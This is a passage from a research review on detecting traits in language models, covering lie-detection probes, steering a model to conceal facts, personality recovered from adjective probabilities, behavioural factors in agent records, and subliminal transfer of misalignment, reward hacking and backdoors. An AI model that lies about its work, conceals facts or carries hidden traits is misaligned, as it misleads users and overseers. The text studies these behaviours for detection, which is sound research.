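Both designs can pick up any difference between the two groups, not just truthfulness. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 8,916 replies from three models, which answered questions either as the Assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician or a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. In the first test, true answers came after the Assistant's prompt and false ones came after a character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers came after the character's prompt. The third separated truth from obedience to the prompt, which asked for an answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it.

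These are AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
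| Simple facts, some after an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the team's own probe. Its perfect score in the third column is unsurprising, because its training data also included cases where truth and obedience conflict. The second column is better evidence, since the probe never saw these characters in training. It also scored 1.000 when the prompt gave a character a private false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13". Training with labels can therefore pick out the Assistant's beliefs rather than a character's, which consistency could not do, as long as the training data contain cases where the two conflict.

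However, these tests can't distinguish a probe that detects lies from one that detects false statements. The team kept only questions that the Assistant answered correctly, so everything the Assistant represented as false was in fact false, and both probes would have scored equally well. Burns and colleagues also scored CCS against the right answers, so their results have the same limitation. To tell the two probes apart, researchers would need questions on which the model is sincerely wrong.

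### Label-free and labelled detectors on the same lies

Al Zami and colleagues compared the two approaches on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that four open models produced. They built their label-free detector much like a persona vector, by subtracting each model's average activation when it played honest characters from its average when it played deceptive ones. The detector doesn't use logical consistency. No one labelled any lies, but people chose the characters, and a model judge discarded replies that weren't fully in role. The team also added ten characters after an earlier set failed on one kind of lie.

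| Test | Label-free direction | Labelled probe | The probe's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, other kinds of lie | 0.916 | 0.732 | One dataset of lies |
| Qwen2.5-72B, other kinds of lie | 0.453 | 0.559 | One dataset of lies |
| Llama, new lies under unfamiliar prompts | 0.977 | 0.971 | Honest and dishonest instructions |
| Public competition, eight datasets | 0.705 | 0.784 | Honest and dishonest instructions |

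The label-free direction also beat the single-dataset probe on two other models, Mistral and Gemma. A labelled probe does badly here mainly when it is trained on only one kind of lie. On Llama, a probe trained on all the other datasets averaged 0.850. It matched the label-free direction once the team excluded one dataset, in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions.

That dataset is the most interesting because the same sentence can be a lie or the truth. A model that writes "I do not know the answer" is lying only if it knows. A direction built just from the ten new characters, some of whom falsely deny knowing things, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, because it responded to the words of a denial. When the team compared only replies with that exact sentence, the main label-free direction scored 0.721 on Llama. About one random direction in forty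 scores 0.733 or more on the same replies, so this result could be luck.

Al Zami and colleagues then tried to measure knowledge directly. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each one. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a "knowledge direction". It scored 0.793 on identical sentences from Llama and 0.840 on those from Mistral, both clearly better than random directions. It barely passed this test on Qwen and failed it on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. This method comes closest to detecting the lie itself, because the words are the same and only the model's knowledge should differ. But the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so subject matter could account for part of the result. An ordinary labelled probe did about as well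 on the Llama sentences, scoring 0.779.

### From single lies to a disposition to deceive

Each of these detectors scores a single reply, so none of them measures a disposition to deceive. A disposition shows in how a model's behaviour changes when it has something to gain from a lie. Researchers could look for one by running a lie detector on many conversations, only some of which give the model a reason to lie, and comparing how often it flags replies in the two groups.

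Current detectors make too many errors for this to be straightforward. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of honest replies, the label-free direction caught 47% of Llama's lies, and no detector they tested this way did better on any model. If a model lied in 100 of 10,000 replies, the detector would catch 47 lies and also flag 99 honest replies, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

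The false alarms may also be more common in the conversations that matter. Earlier probes sometimes reacted to situations that merely involved deception, so a detector could flag more replies in a conversation about fraud even if the model stayed honest. To rule this out, researchers would need honest replies from the same situations and would have to verify that they were honest.

The direction built from deceptive characters affects behaviour. Al Zami and colleagues gave Llama 27 role-plays in which it had an awkward fact to hide, and scored its answers from 0 (concealing the fact) to 1 (disclosing it). Adding the direction lowered the average score from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. The steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may work by making the model play one of them. Like other steering results, this isn't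 evidence that the model has a disposition to deceive.

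## Traits recovered from the probabilities of adjectives

The deception detectors above work on a model's activations, but other methods need only its outputs, either the text it writes or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The simplest is a questionnaire, but a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour poorly. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, had models describe other people instead. If the lexical hypothesis is right, a model trained on language may have learned which trait words go together. The team reports that its models "rediscover" the Big Five.

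### From a story to a hundred probabilities

The procedure has five steps:

1. The model reads a personal story. GPT-4 wrote the 208 stories in the study.
2. A prompt then asks for one adjective that describes the author's personality. It ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be the adjective.
3. For each of 100 adjectives, the researchers calculate the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model continues with that word. This gives a table with a row for each story and a column for each adjective.
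4. They subtract each column's average.
5. They run singular value decomposition on the table and keep the first five components.

The model does not have to write the adjectives. If a word has several tokens ("sophisticated" has four in Llama 3), the researchers add up the tokens' log-probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it.

Centring matters because some words are much more common than others. Across the stories, "introverted" had an average log-probability of −5.7, or about 1 in 300, while "unenvious" had −20, or about 1 in 485 million. That gap comes mostly from how people use English rather than from any author. After centring, each entry shows whether a word is more likely for this author than for the others.

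### Four stories by hand

The table below has invented log-probabilities for four stories and four adjectives. The authors are outgoing or shy, and tidy or messy.

| Author of the story | Talkative | Quiet | Organized | Sloppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing and tidy | −6 | −9 | −8 | −13 |
| Outgoing and messy | −6 | −9 | −10 | −11 |
| Shy and tidy | −10 | −5 | −8 | −13 |
| Shy and messy | −10 | −5 | −10 | −11 |
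| Average | −8 | −7 | −9 | −12 |

"Sloppy" is the least likely word in every row, even for the messy authors. Once we subtract the averages, the first row becomes (2, −2, 1, −1) and the last becomes (−2, 2, −1, 1). A value of 2 means the word is about seven times as likely as usual.

The first component is (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), which contrasts "talkative" with "quiet". The stories' projections onto it are 2.83 or −2.83, with a variance of 8. The second is (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71), which contrasts "organized" with "sloppy" and has a variance of 2. The first component accounts for 80% of the variance and the second for the other 20%. For every story, the signs of the two projections correctly show whether the author is outgoing or shy and tidy or messy.

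In the real table, the first five components accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and the singular values dropped noticeably after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched the components, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

### How well the signs predicted the traits

Each story had five binary labels, such as extraverted or introverted. The researchers compared these labels with the signs of the story's projections. The table shows the accuracy averaged over the five traits.

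| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4 to judge the traits directly | 0.698 |
| Signs of the five components, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.791 |
| DeBERTaV3, a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled stories | 0.867 |
| Labelled regression on the 100 log-probabilities, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.912 |

The last row uses Lasso regression, which learns from the labels and gives most adjectives a weight of zero. The improvements the paper highlights, of up to 5 points over fine-tuned models and 21 over direct questions, come from this labelled version. Without labels, the method uses only the sign of a projection, yet it still beat direct questions by about 9 points and fell about 8 points short of the fine-tuned model.

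Accuracy also varied by model, with the unlabelled average ranging from 0.667 to 0.793 across eight Llama models. In three of four pairs, the chat version was less accurate than its base model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average fell from 0.791 to 0.707. Chat training may distort the probabilities of words that a polite assistant would avoid, though the team didn't investigate this.

Components found without labels still have to be named. *Implicit Personality Traits in Language Models and Their Identification Without Labels* matches them to traits by looking at which Big Five adjectives have the largest loadings and which story labels each component predicts best. The two methods agree reasonably well for most components, but the second component is harder to name. It has "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" at one end and "daring", "energetic" and "creative" at the other. Of its 20 most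 extreme adjectives, nine are markers of extraversion and only four of openness, so someone with just the adjectives might well have called it extraversion. It was named "openness" largely because it predicted the openness labels 80% of the time and the extraversion labels 66% of the time.

### The five traits were already in the stories

A bigger problem for the claim of rediscovery is that GPT-4 wrote each story after being told to be a character with five stated traits, for example extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. Each trait had two options, which made 32 combinations, and GPT-4 wrote ten stories for each. The dataset includes only the 208 of these 320 stories that used no explicit trait words.

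In the hand-worked example, two choices produced two components. Five choices should produce about five if they affect the model's probabilities, so the drop after the fifth component is expected from the instructions. Varying honesty as well might have added a sixth component, and leaving out neuroticism would probably have reduced the number to four.

The choice of adjectives also favours the Big Five. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published them in 1992 as markers for the five traits, with 20 words for each. The stories, the columns of the table and the names of the components therefore all came from the theory that the analysis was meant to rediscover.

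The experiment shows that one model can write a personality into a story without naming it, and that another can recover it well enough to change the probabilities it assigns to a hundred adjectives. That is useful for judging characters in text. It doesn't show how a model would divide up personality if nobody had divided it up first, and it concerns the author of a story, not the model's own character. Using stories by real people, with their personalities rated by friends, would have avoided much of the circularity.

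### Adjectives without authors

An older project, *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022), used no stories. It gave DeBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, sentences of the form "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and [trait word] personality". The model has to use the trait word to predict what belongs in the blanks. For each trait word, Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists of 1,024 numbers that the model computed at the blanks, just before it turned them into probabilities. These numbers are activations, but they summarise which words the model treats as likely next to the trait word.

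Cutler and Condon did this for 435 trait words, correlated every pair of lists and ran principal component analysis. They compared the results with a classic 1996 dataset in which people rated themselves or someone they knew on the same words. They had first reproduced the Big Five from those ratings with their own software, so a mismatch between the two results could not come from the statistics.

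The correlations from the model and from the human ratings had the same sign for 75% of the 94,395 pairs of words. In most of the other pairs, the human correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. Only 4.5% of all pairs had a clear correlation in the ratings and the opposite sign in the model. The model's correlations were about three times as strong, with an average absolute value of 0.25, compared with 0.09 in the ratings.

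The first three components had Tucker congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with those from the ratings, and only the first reached the usual cut-off for fair agreement. Cutler and Condon call the three components affiliation, dynamism and order, which are versions of agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. The fourth component mixed neuroticism and openness, with "emotional" and "melancholic" next to "philosophical", and the fifth was small and hard to interpret.

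This pattern held up well when Cutler and Condon changed the set-up:

- **Words:** The first three components reappeared with 83 words from a learner's dictionary and with nearly 18,000 from Allport and Odbert's list.
- **Sentences:** Seven of eight sentences gave much the same three components, including one about in-laws and one about an arch enemy. The fourth and fifth varied from sentence to sentence.
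- **Models:** The choice among 18 models mattered most. Large, recent ones agreed, while a model trained to detect toxic comments produced a single component. None recovered neuroticism or openness as separate components.

A side experiment shows again that the largest component need not be about personality. When Cutler and Condon put the English words and their Spanish translations together into a multilingual model, the first component separated English from Spanish, and the second was affiliation.

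The missing traits may reflect limits of the Big Five as well as of the model. In the human ratings, the first two or three components stayed much the same regardless of how many the researchers extracted, while the last two depended more on rotation. All five together explained only 22% of the variance. Cutler and Condon take this as a reason to doubt that neuroticism and openness are among the few most basic dimensions, though they accept both as real and useful traits.

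Cutler and Condon's study is the most informative comparison with Suh and colleagues, who found all of the Big Five traits. Suh and colleagues' stories varied neuroticism and openness as often as the other three traits, whereas Cutler and Condon's sentences did not force those two to vary. The studies also used different models, and a newer model might separate more traits. But until someone repeats the word-only analysis with a current model, the design of the stories is the simpler explanation for the two extra components.

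### One factor for good and bad

When even fewer components are kept, the result looks more like a measure of approval than a list of traits. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) reports that language-model data for three classic sets of trait words share one general factor, which ranges from socially desirable to undesirable. This factor correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in human ratings and persisted across different prompts and statistical methods. Psychologists had found such a factor in people long before. *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?* (Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu, 2021) describes many studies that found it, although its meaning is still disputed.

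This is consistent with the three components. Cutler and Condon's first component has "amiable", "generous" and "kind" at one end, along with "intelligent", which has a loading of 0.77. Intelligence has little to do with agreeableness, but calling someone intelligent is a compliment. Whether the component looks more like agreeableness or overall goodness depends partly on the rotation. Neuroticism and openness also matched the first component better than any other, probably because calling someone nervous is a mild criticism and calling someone imaginative is praise.

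The stories in Suh and colleagues' study were poorly suited to showing a factor that separates good qualities from bad ones. The instructions paired kindness with carelessness as often as with diligence, so the characters' good qualities didn't go together as they tend to in people's descriptions of each other. Accordingly, the study's first component put "careless" at the same end as "energetic".

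A strong general factor makes it harder to identify a particular bad trait. A model that gives "deceitful" a high probability may be describing someone generally unpleasant, in which case "lazy" and "stupid" will also become more likely. The evidence for deceitfulness in particular is how much more the probability of "deceitful" rises than the probabilities of other insults.

### Clusters that were not the Big Five

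Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, tried to build a theory of personality from words alone, but did not recover either five traits or three. They used a sentence encoder to turn each of 2,818 trait adjectives from the classic lists into 768 numbers, then grouped the words with k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

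The final analysis used six clusters. The tightest contained words such as "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unlikable", which all have a negative prefix and describe someone unfavorably but don't describe a single trait. A second set of clusters, made from the 1,945 adjectives that appeared in a sample of Reddit comments, mostly reflected general description and negative feeling.

Bouguettaya and Stuart compared both sets with a Big Five model, in which each trait's centre was the average of its marker adjectives. When they sorted the adjectives used in Reddit communities, one of the word-only clusters accounted for more than 83% of the mentions in most communities. The Big Five categories varied more. The ADHD forum had the highest share of language about conscientiousness (15.5%), and the marriage forum had the highest share about neuroticism (19.1%). They conclude that the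 Big Five describes these communities better. However, people on an ADHD forum talk about being organised because they struggle with it, so the percentages may reflect topics more than personalities.

The researchers also measured how close each of 300 questionnaire items came to its nearest centre, on average:

| Model | Fit score |
|---|---|
| Big Five | 0.3121 |
| Clusters of the 2,818 adjectives | 0.3082 |
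| Clusters of the Reddit adjectives | 0.2974 |

The Big Five scores about 1% higher than the first set of clusters and 5% higher than the second. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores. Six centres give an item more chances of a close match than five do, which favours the clusters. But the questionnaire was designed to measure the Big Five and the marker adjectives came from the same tradition, which favours the Big Five. A gap of 0.004 is too small to show that one model organises personality better.

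### Language or method?

The failure to find the Big Five could mean that the structure isn't in the language, or that this method can't find it. K-means is an odd choice for finding traits, because it groups nearby points and a trait has two opposite ends. If "warm" is at (1, 0), "cold" at (−1, 0), "able" at (0, 1) and "inept" at (0, −1), principal component analysis finds the plane containing the warmth and competence axes. K-means with two clusters instead minimises the total squared distance from the words to their cluster centres. Grouping by approval ("warm" with "able", "cold" with "inept") gives a total of 2, which is better than the 4 from grouping by trait ("warm" with "cold", "able" with "inept").

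The encoder's training should have reduced this problem. According to its model card, dwulff's *mpnet-personality*, its developers trained it on the correlations between 200,000 pairs of personality items, ignoring whether each was positive or negative. Items about kindness and cruelty should therefore have similar embeddings, which would help k-means group words by trait. But the card also warns that the encoder works less well on texts other than personality items, and Bouguettaya and Stuart gave it single adjectives. The cluster of "un-" words suggests that the encoder responded partly to the words' form.

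The same training makes it hard to call the result atheoretical, because the correlations came from people's answers to questionnaires and gave the encoder human judgments about which traits go together. Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that their choice of encoder may have given the Big Five an unnatural advantage. They also tried a general-purpose encoder, BERT and other clustering methods, and report little difference. This is evidence against blaming one encoder or k-means alone. But any method that sorts words into separate groups has trouble with traits that overlap or have two opposite ends.

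Their own check on the questionnaire items also points to the method. They ran k-means with five clusters on the 300 items and recovered every Big Five trait except extraversion. Cutler and Condon had found extraversion in nearly every analysis but never found neuroticism or openness as separate components. If both results simply reflected the structure of English, they should agree on which traits are easy to find.

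K-means can produce the Big Five when the adjectives are chosen to represent those traits. *Embedded Personalities* (Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2025) ran it on 100 adjectives, using an older type of encoder that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Five clusters scored best on a standard measure of separation, and they largely matched the Big Five. But the list contained 20 adjectives picked for each trait, and half of the list came from asking GPT-4o for Big Five adjectives. A follow-up, *Semantic Factor Analysis* (Müller, 2026), weights the words by human participants' data, which adds another source of information about the expected traits.

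The choice of adjectives also matters for deceptiveness. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) ran a factor analysis of adjectives on a population of simulated people and found five factors: introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and a folksy, unbookish quality labelled "provincial". The nine words that loaded most strongly on dishonesty were near-synonyms such as "deceptive", "sly" and "underhanded", so the factor may partly reflect how many such words the list contained. The 100 adjectives that Suh and colleagues used include no word for lying or flattery.

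## Traits recovered from records of behaviour

The experiments with adjectives mostly concerned how models describe people. Two projects from 2026 studied how models themselves behave. One analysed conversations with a single model, and the other records of 80 models carrying out tasks.

### Four factors in one model's conversations

*Persona Cartography* (2026) is mainly about adapters that raise or lower the Big Five, but it also reports a search for traits that were not defined in advance. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user, who was one of 25 types of person and followed one of 100 scripts. They then added 72 questions to each conversation, and the model had to choose between two answers to each question.

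Factor analysis of the answers gave four factors, which the researchers named tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care in claiming to know things). Nobody labelled the conversations, but people wrote the questions that the model answered.

The factors had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.87 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the questions behind one factor agree with each other. For k questions with an average correlation of r, it is:

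α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. Alpha rises with the number of questions, so it can be high even when the questions are only loosely related. If each factor used 18 of the 72 questions, an average correlation of 0.125 between questions would give an alpha of 0.72, and 0.27 would give 0.87. The factors partly reappeared with other models, and also when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the questionnaire.

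The analysis compared conversations with one model, so the factors describe how those conversations differ. If the model takes more initiative with a hesitant user than with a bossy one, an initiative factor can appear even though the model's character stays the same. As with sampled answers to one prompt, the analysis can't detect a trait that the model shows equally every time.

The researchers also trained one adapter to raise initiative, the factor that explained the most variance, and another to lower it. The first raised initiative as intended, while the second had a weaker and less specific effect. Both reduced epistemic caution. Because the researchers trained them to have opposite effects on initiative, the most likely cause of this shared reduction is the training procedure. A control adapter, trained to leave the Big Five traits unchanged, supports this explanation. It changed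 the rate at which the model wrongly apologised after a user's mistaken objection almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) call such side effects "drift" in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. Their models changed in characteristic ways whichever trait the researchers targeted, and Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model. An adapter that changes a trait is therefore weak evidence about that trait until researchers compare it with adapters for other traits.

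### From 345,667 records to 318 numbers

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 published records of models working as agents, which means using tools to carry out tasks in many steps, such as fixing software or searching the web. They identified traits from these records rather than from models' answers to a questionnaire about a conversation.

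Zhao and colleagues analysed only about 8% of the records. They dropped records that were too short or came from models outside their target group, and kept only models that had attempted at least two types of task. They then took at most 30 records for each combination of model, task and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results). This left 27,803 records from 80 models, 12 types of task and 50 harnesses. All 21 sources are benchmarks, so the models were being tested rather than working for customers, although Zhao and colleagues describe the records as "in the wild".

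The team turned each record into 318 numerical features. For 211 of them, the model GPT-OSS-120B read every step an agent took and sorted short quotes from it into ten groups of behaviour, such as planning, reasoning and executing. The team then calculated how often each group occurred, which groups occurred together, which followed which, and whether they came early or late. The other 107 features came from LIWC-22, a program that mostly measures the share of words in categories such as politeness and negation. Nobody labelled any traits, but the model labelled nearly a million steps using categories that researchers had drawn up.

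Tasks and harnesses also affect behaviour. A model may plan more because its harness asks for a plan, so the team estimated these effects for each feature:

y = μ + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

Here y is the feature's value in one record and μ is a baseline. The team subtracted the task and harness effects and added back their average over all records. Suppose planning occurs in 60% of a record's steps, the task adds 15 points, the harness adds 5, and the two effects together average 10 points over all records. The adjusted value is 60 − 20 + 10 = 50%. The equation needs a model effect because some harnesses were used mostly with one model. Without it, the estimated harness effect would include that model's habits, and the subtraction would remove them.

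### Three filters

Most of the 318 features might say nothing about a model's character, so the team applied three filters to the adjusted values.

The stability filter checks whether a model behaves the same way across records of one type of task. The team split each model's records for each task at random into halves, averaged the feature in each half, and calculated the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Half the records give a less reliable average than all of them, so the team corrected r and required the result to be at least 0.7:

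stability = 2r / (1 + r)

The consistency filter checks whether differences between models carry over from one type of task to another. For each pair of tasks, the team correlated the models' averages on one with their averages on the other. The mean correlation had to be at least 0.3, about as high as such correlations usually get in studies of people.

The discriminability filter checks whether models differ enough for the feature to tell them apart. It uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between models rather than between records of the same model, and requires at least 0.10:

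ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

The table shows two real features and one invented one.

| Feature | Stability | Consistency | ICC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "we" | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.49 | Passes easily |
| "Authentic" writing | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.11 | Barely passes |
| Giving in to objections (invented) | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Fails |

In the invented case, the two halves correlate at 0.8, so stability is 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89. But suppose the models' averages correlate at 0.5 between dialogue and office work, 0.1 between dialogue and coding, and 0 between office work and coding. The mean of these three correlations is 0.2, so the team would discard the feature even though it reliably distinguishes models in dialogue.

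Of the 318 features, 179 passed the stability filter, 118 of those also passed the consistency filter, and 79 passed all three.

### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues ran separate factor analyses on the 31 remaining features about actions and the 48 about language. Using parallel analysis, they kept two factors for actions, planful and deliberate, and four for language.

| Factor | A model with a high score… | High | Low |
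|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | states its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | analyses what it sees before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Newer Qwen models |
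| Energetic | narrates its checks, with remarks like "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | uses "not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near average |

The features don't fully support some of the factor names. A model can say "please" and "we" throughout a task and still do it irresponsibly, so "courteous" might have been a better name for that factor. Scores on the planful factor also depend on whether the records include a model's reasoning, which they do only where its developer reveals it. OpenAI mostly hides its models' raw reasoning, which may partly explain why almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planning.

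To see whether the factors depended on any one type of task, the team repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one type each time. The two action factors reappeared in every repetition, with a Tucker congruence of at least 0.97. The language factors were less stable, and their number differed from four in half of the repetitions. The absolutist factor had a congruence of only 0.61 when the team left out software engineering, and no counterpart when it left out dialogue.

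The list of models has separate rows for "claude-opus-4-5" and "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which look like two names for one model. Their scores differ by less than one standard deviation on five of the factors, but on the absolutist factor one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. If they are the same model, we can probably learn little about any individual model from its score on that factor.

The action factors are the most reproducible, but they depend heavily on GPT-OSS-120B's labels. A person who labelled 56 of the same steps agreed with it only modestly, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The person found planning in 11 steps and reasoning in 8, while GPT-OSS-120B found them in 22 and 18. These behaviours define the planful and deliberate factors. If GPT-OSS-120B overcounts planning equally for every model, it would still rank the models correctly, but if it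 responds to phrases like "next, I will", its labels would partly measure style. Fifty-six steps from eight records are too few to tell which is happening.

The team also didn't repeat the analysis with one developer's models left out. That check would be useful because models from one company often share training methods, so the 80 models amount to fewer than 80 independent cases.

### What models report about themselves

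Zhao and colleagues compared their factors with the same models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even among pairs that should match, the energetic factor correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07, and the responsible factor had a slightly negative correlation with agreeableness. In people, self-reports and matching behaviour correlate at around 0.30.

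The mismatch might arise because psychologists designed the Big Five for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. Factor analysis of the answers gave five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

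Self-reports still barely matched behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09. The best match was for verbosity, at 0.40. The correlation was −0.10 for deference, the trait that sounds closest to sycophancy, though it mostly means staying within the request and withholding judgment. Guardedness was the clearest failure, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable but correlated with self-reports at −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

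Contreras also found that models' self-reports of responsiveness, a broad factor for being a good assistant, correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With only 25 models, this difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). If the difference holds up, a questionnaire could seem valid when researchers check it against a model judge, even though people's ratings would not support it.

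These results also bear on *Persona Cartography*. Its four factors have lower alphas than the questionnaire that failed to predict behaviour, which scored above 0.93, so they may fail too. They may also do better, because the model answered after a long conversation and could draw on its own replies, whereas Contreras asked each question in a fresh conversation. Researchers could test this by having people rate the 2,500 conversations for tone, initiative and the other factors, then comparing the ratings with the model's answers.

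### Where sycophancy and deception would show up

Sycophancy could affect several of the features that Zhao and colleagues kept. LIWC-22 counts words of assent, such as "yes" and "OK", and this feature passed all three filters, so some models consistently use such words more than others. But it loaded only weakly on all four language factors. Politeness loaded on the responsible factor and positive emotion on the energetic one. A flattering model might therefore score slightly higher on several factors, as might one that was merely friendly.

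Deceptiveness is harder to find this way because, as with false denials of knowledge, the same words can be a lie or the truth. If an agent writes "I ran the tests and they all passed", LIWC-22 gives identical counts whether or not the agent ran them. GPT-OSS-120B receives recent steps and the latest tool output, but its ten groups include none for claims that contradict the record. None of the 318 features directly measures whether a claim matches earlier events.

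Even if someone added such a feature, the filters would probably remove it. A model that lies only when a task goes badly may lie in coding and not in dialogue, which lowers consistency. Rare lying also fails the discriminability filter. If one of the 80 models lied in 5% of its records and no other model ever lied, the ICC would be only about 0.05, and the team would discard the feature. The filters suit traits that show all the time, such as working style, but remove most traits that depend on temptation.

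None of the six factors concerns cheating, though the data may well have contained examples of it. One source, MALT, is a collection of behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations, and 893 of its records were in the final sample.

Researchers can get better coverage by naming the traits, as Hunter and colleagues did with 24, including sycophancy and power-seeking. They wrote questions for each trait, had a model judge score the answers, then raised one trait at a time and measured the effect on the others. This gives an implicit trait structure based on behaviour, and factor analysis found three clusters of traits that explained about half of the variance. When the team trained models on examples of a trait, the side effects in one model predicted those in another well (a rank correlation of 0.71). Correlations between traits in people predicted them much less well (0.32). For example,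 training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what would be expected from human psychology.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these methods rely on signs of a trait that a reader, a judge or a word count can recognise in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through text without such signs, which they called subliminal learning. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they trained another copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls far more often than before.

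Other traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that misalignment can. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same for a tendency to hack in an agent's environment and for a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off), though the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire both the teacher's trait and others related to it.

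*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model can acquire a love of owls by training on numbers written by a teacher model that was instructed to love owls. The instruction has roughly the same effect on the teacher as adding a steering vector to its activations. That vector makes the teacher write about owls when animals come up, but it also slightly shifts the probabilities of numbers in a way specific to the model. Training on the numbers gives the student a similar vector, which also affects what the student writes about animals.

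The team tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while leaving the instruction in place, and almost none of the trait reached the student. The trait did reach the student when they dropped the instruction and steered the teacher with the vector instead. The account also explains why some traits don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, including rabbits and frogs, steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the vector never made it prefer the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

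Subliminal learning may be less common in practice than these results suggest. It works most reliably when teacher and student come from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed to the student when it was trained with LoRA adapters, but not when training changed all the weights. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes a similar claim, but the paper also notes that the effect is reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, whose training procedure isn't public.

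The result means that finding no sign of a trait in one kind of task is weak evidence that the trait is absent. Neither a careful reader nor LIWC-22 could detect the preference for owls in a list of numbers, but the student showed it clearly when asked about animals. When a trait is unknown, nobody knows which outputs would reveal it.

### Looking for what stays the same

Egan and colleagues propose a way to find such a trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher produce several datasets for different tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each, and record how its weights change. The tasks require different skills, so most of the change varies between datasets, but the teacher's trait should add nearly the same change every time.

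Suppose each change in the weights has just two entries, one for the trait and one for a skill, and four datasets produce (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 8) and (1.1, 8). The average is (1, 5), which mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9. Dividing each average by its variance gives (100, 0.56), which points almost entirely towards the trait. With many entries that vary together, the calculation becomes:

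u = S⁻¹m

Here m is the average change and S is the table of variances and covariances. This method can find a constant trait, whereas PCA on the same four changes would return the skill.

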